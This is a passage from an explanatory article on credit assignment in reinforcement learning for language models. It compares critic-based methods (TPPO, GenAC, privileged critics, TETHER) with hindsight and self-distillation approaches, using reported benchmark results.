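If success and failure are equally likely, and the next token is four times as common in rollouts that succeed as in those that fail, the odds of success become 4 to 1 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A standard critic predicts the value from scratch at each position, whereas the TPPO critic predicts the shift at each position and adds the shifts up, so it has to represent changes in value directly. It still learns only from whether the whole rollout succeeded.

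Shan and colleagues think the problem is that the critic scores a partial solution after a single pass through the network, when judging a half-finished proof may take many steps of reasoning. They cite a theoretical result that some value functions require more sequential computation than a network of fixed depth can do. In their tests, standard critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters all ended up with similar errors. Their method, GenAC, has the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10, and trains it by reinforcement learning to make that score match the outcome. This *generative critic* picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for a standard critic and 12.5% for guessing.

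A critic needs more than general ability, because a value is the chance that one particular policy will succeed, which depends on how good that policy is. GPT-5, given the same instructions but no training as a critic, had more than twice the squared error of the trained 8-billion-parameter critic (0.129 against 0.051).

Both methods improved the policy as well:

| New method | Starting model | GRPO | PPO, standard critic | New critic |
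|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| GenAC | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

The scores are average accuracies on different sets of mathematics benchmarks, so they can't be used to compare TPPO with GenAC. Some benchmarks appear in both papers, however. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 85.4% with TPPO, while the same starting model reached 87.2% with plain GRPO in Shan and colleagues' experiments. On the 2024 AIME competition, the figures were 25.8% with TPPO and 26.5% with GRPO. The two groups used different training problems and evaluation settings, but part of TPPO's large gains may reflect weak baselines.

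It is also unclear whether better tracking explains TPPO's lead. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and compared critics trained with the same loss, the new design got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time and the standard one 50.7%. During TPPO's training, the gap was about 4 to 7 points, and the share of resulting advantages with the correct sign was 15 to 20 points higher. TPPO's updates were also smaller, and its policy kept exploring for longer, so the benefit may come as much from stability as from finer credit assignment.

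GenAC's gain of 1.5 points is smaller, and each iteration takes about 2.1 times as much computation as one of standard PPO. Shan and colleagues repeated the comparison with several seeds, and GenAC stayed clearly ahead. They didn't test whether GRPO would have matched GenAC by using the same computation for larger batches, which Wei and colleagues' results suggest is possible.

Another way to make the critic's task easier is to give it information hidden from the policy. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman and colleagues train such *privileged critics*. In a Sudoku task, for example, the policy fills in one cell per turn, and a standard critic has to work out much of the puzzle to tell whether a half-filled grid can still be completed. The privileged critic sees the solved grid and only has to compare the two. The extra information introduces no bias at λ = 1, as long as it doesn't depend on the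 token that the critic is judging. The critic can therefore see the solved grid, but not the result of the current attempt.

Privileged critics gave the highest training rewards in all four settings, with the largest improvement on Sudoku. When the task was to predict a program's input or output, the critic saw the model's three other attempts at the same problem and their rewards, but no official answer. That was enough to outperform GRPO, which the standard critic did not. These scores come from the training tasks, and the comparison uses equal numbers of rollouts without accounting for the critic's extra computation.

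Wei and colleagues also gave their critics privileged information, including the hidden tests for the terminal tasks. In mathematics, using privileged rather than ordinary critics made almost no difference to the policy's accuracy, at most 0.9 points on validation problems. The privileged critic was hardly better at predicting the result near the start of an answer. It was far better towards the end, when it could compare the model's solution with the correct one, but by then most of the decisions that matter have already been made. A Sudoku solution helps from the first move, which may be why privileged information helped more in Sudoku.

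Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a hedge against bad critics, called TETHER. It uses the baseline

$$b_t = (1-w)\,\bar r_{\text{others}} + w\,V_t$$

where $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. The weight $w$ starts at 0, which is essentially GRPO, and after each batch moves towards whatever value would have predicted the rewards best. If half the other rollouts passed, the critic gives a 90% chance, and $w$ is 0.25, the baseline is 0.6. TETHER beat the standard critic on all four tasks they tried. It beat GRPO on two and matched it on one, but fell short on Sudoku, where the standard critic had done worst. A critic that misleads the policy early on can apparently do damage that the policy doesn't make up later.

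### Value functions without recursive bootstrapping

In their main experiments, all four groups trained their critics on final outcomes, as in Monte Carlo learning. Every position in a successful rollout got a target of 1 and every position in a failed one got 0, so no critic learned from its own later predictions. The results are therefore evidence about value functions, but much weaker evidence about the "recursive bootstrapping" that Silver and colleagues describe in *Reward is enough*.

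Some of the policies did bootstrap, because with λ below 1 their advantages include the critic's later predictions. This bootstrapping added little in Wei and colleagues' control tasks, where PPO without it scored within 0.004, on a 0-to-1 scale, of the most lightly bootstrapped version. The small test of λ = 0.999888 is the main sign in these papers that a little bootstrapping can help a language model.

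Training the critic this way makes sense because two long pieces of text almost never pass through the same state, so bootstrapping has little information to combine across them. Its errors could also build up over 10,000 tokens. The true outcome is available as soon as the rollout ends, usually within minutes.

That last reason weakens as tasks get longer. If an agent worked on a project for weeks, as in Sutskever's example and Patel's example of the founder, waiting for the outcome would greatly delay learning, and it would be worth accepting a good deal of bias to learn sooner. Venkatraman and colleagues mention updating the policy before a rollout has finished as a possible future use of value functions, but in their own experiments they always wait for the grade.

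### Learning from hindsight

A finished rollout contains more information than its grade, and some methods use it without training a critic. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, have the model look back at its own actions. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model how a successful attempt ended and measures how probable each earlier action now seems. The ideal version multiplies an action's credit by

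$$\frac{\Pr(\text{action}\mid\text{state, success})}{\Pr(\text{action}\mid\text{state})}$$

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. An action that raises the chance from 25% to 50% has a ratio of 2, and one that makes no difference has a ratio of 1. HCAPO is meant to use the language model's existing knowledge to get the same information a critic would provide.

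In practice the estimate is rough, because HCAPO replaces the denominator with the average hindsight score of all the actions in the rollout. An action may therefore score highly just because it is easy to predict. HCAPO adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage, which limits the harm. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld success rate to 96.9%.

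*Self-distillation* turns feedback from the environment into a target for every token. In SDPO, a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* by Jonas Hübotter and colleagues (2026), the model first attempts a task and gets feedback, such as the error message from a program it wrote. The same model then acts as a teacher. With the feedback in view, it goes through the original attempt and gives new probabilities for each token. Training moves the model without the feedback, the student, towards the teacher, typically by minimising

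$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h_t,\text{feedback})\big)$$

where $h_t$ is the text up to token $t$, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a program crashes because it divides by the length of an empty list. GRPO would lower the probability of every token in the program equally. A teacher that has read the error message would mainly change its mind about the line with the division, and could favour a version that checks the length first.

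This supplies information that a count of reward bits leaves out. Privileged critics can't use the error message without biasing the update, because the message depends on the tokens the critic is evaluating.

The drawback of self-distillation is that it changes the model's objective. The student learns to imitate the teacher, which may be wrong or may take a shortcut that makes sense only if you have seen the feedback. Venkatraman and colleagues report that several such methods needed extra stabilising techniques and careful tuning to match GRPO. They are promoting privileged critics as the alternative, so they have some reason to stress the difficulties.

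### Where the first successes come from

None of this helps a model that always fails. Venkatraman and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, which they used for their other tasks, got no training signal on a set of formal mathematics problems, so they switched to the newer Qwen3.5-4B, which solved enough of the problems to learn from them.

In Patel's view, pretraining mainly helps reinforcement learning by raising the pass rate from practically zero to a level where the model can start to learn from reward. Wei and colleagues' starting models already solved about 20% of the mathematics test problems and 18% of the terminal tasks. For training, the researchers kept only the mathematics problems that a related model solved between one and four times in five attempts. Their experiments therefore show how well different methods use successes, but not how a model would find its first one.

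A model that already succeeds has little left to learn, so a high initial pass rate isn't always best. Asadulaev and colleagues try to predict which pretraining stage is the best starting point for reinforcement learning. They expect the largest gains from a model that can pass credit back well but still has room to improve.

Sutton rejects pretraining as a foundation for learning from experience. When Patel suggested in their interview that imitating human text gives a model a useful prior, Sutton answered that a prior has to be about something. In his view, predicting what people would write involves no goal, so nothing in it makes one action better than another, and there is no true answer for the prior to approximate. He added that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then move on to methods that learn from experience, but that in the past they have become attached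 to the human knowledge, and other methods have overtaken theirs.

The first of these arguments is hard to reconcile with the training results. Once a checker defines success, some of the model's existing behaviors are much better than others. A model that starts with a pass rate of 20% has already learned something relevant to the goal, even though it learned this before it had a goal.

A stronger argument comes from Go, where the successors to DeepMind's original AlphaGo surpassed it without the human games it first learned from. But those programs could get their first wins through self-play, against an opponent of equal strength. A task in a computer terminal has no such opponent, and an untrained network typing random characters would fail it every time.
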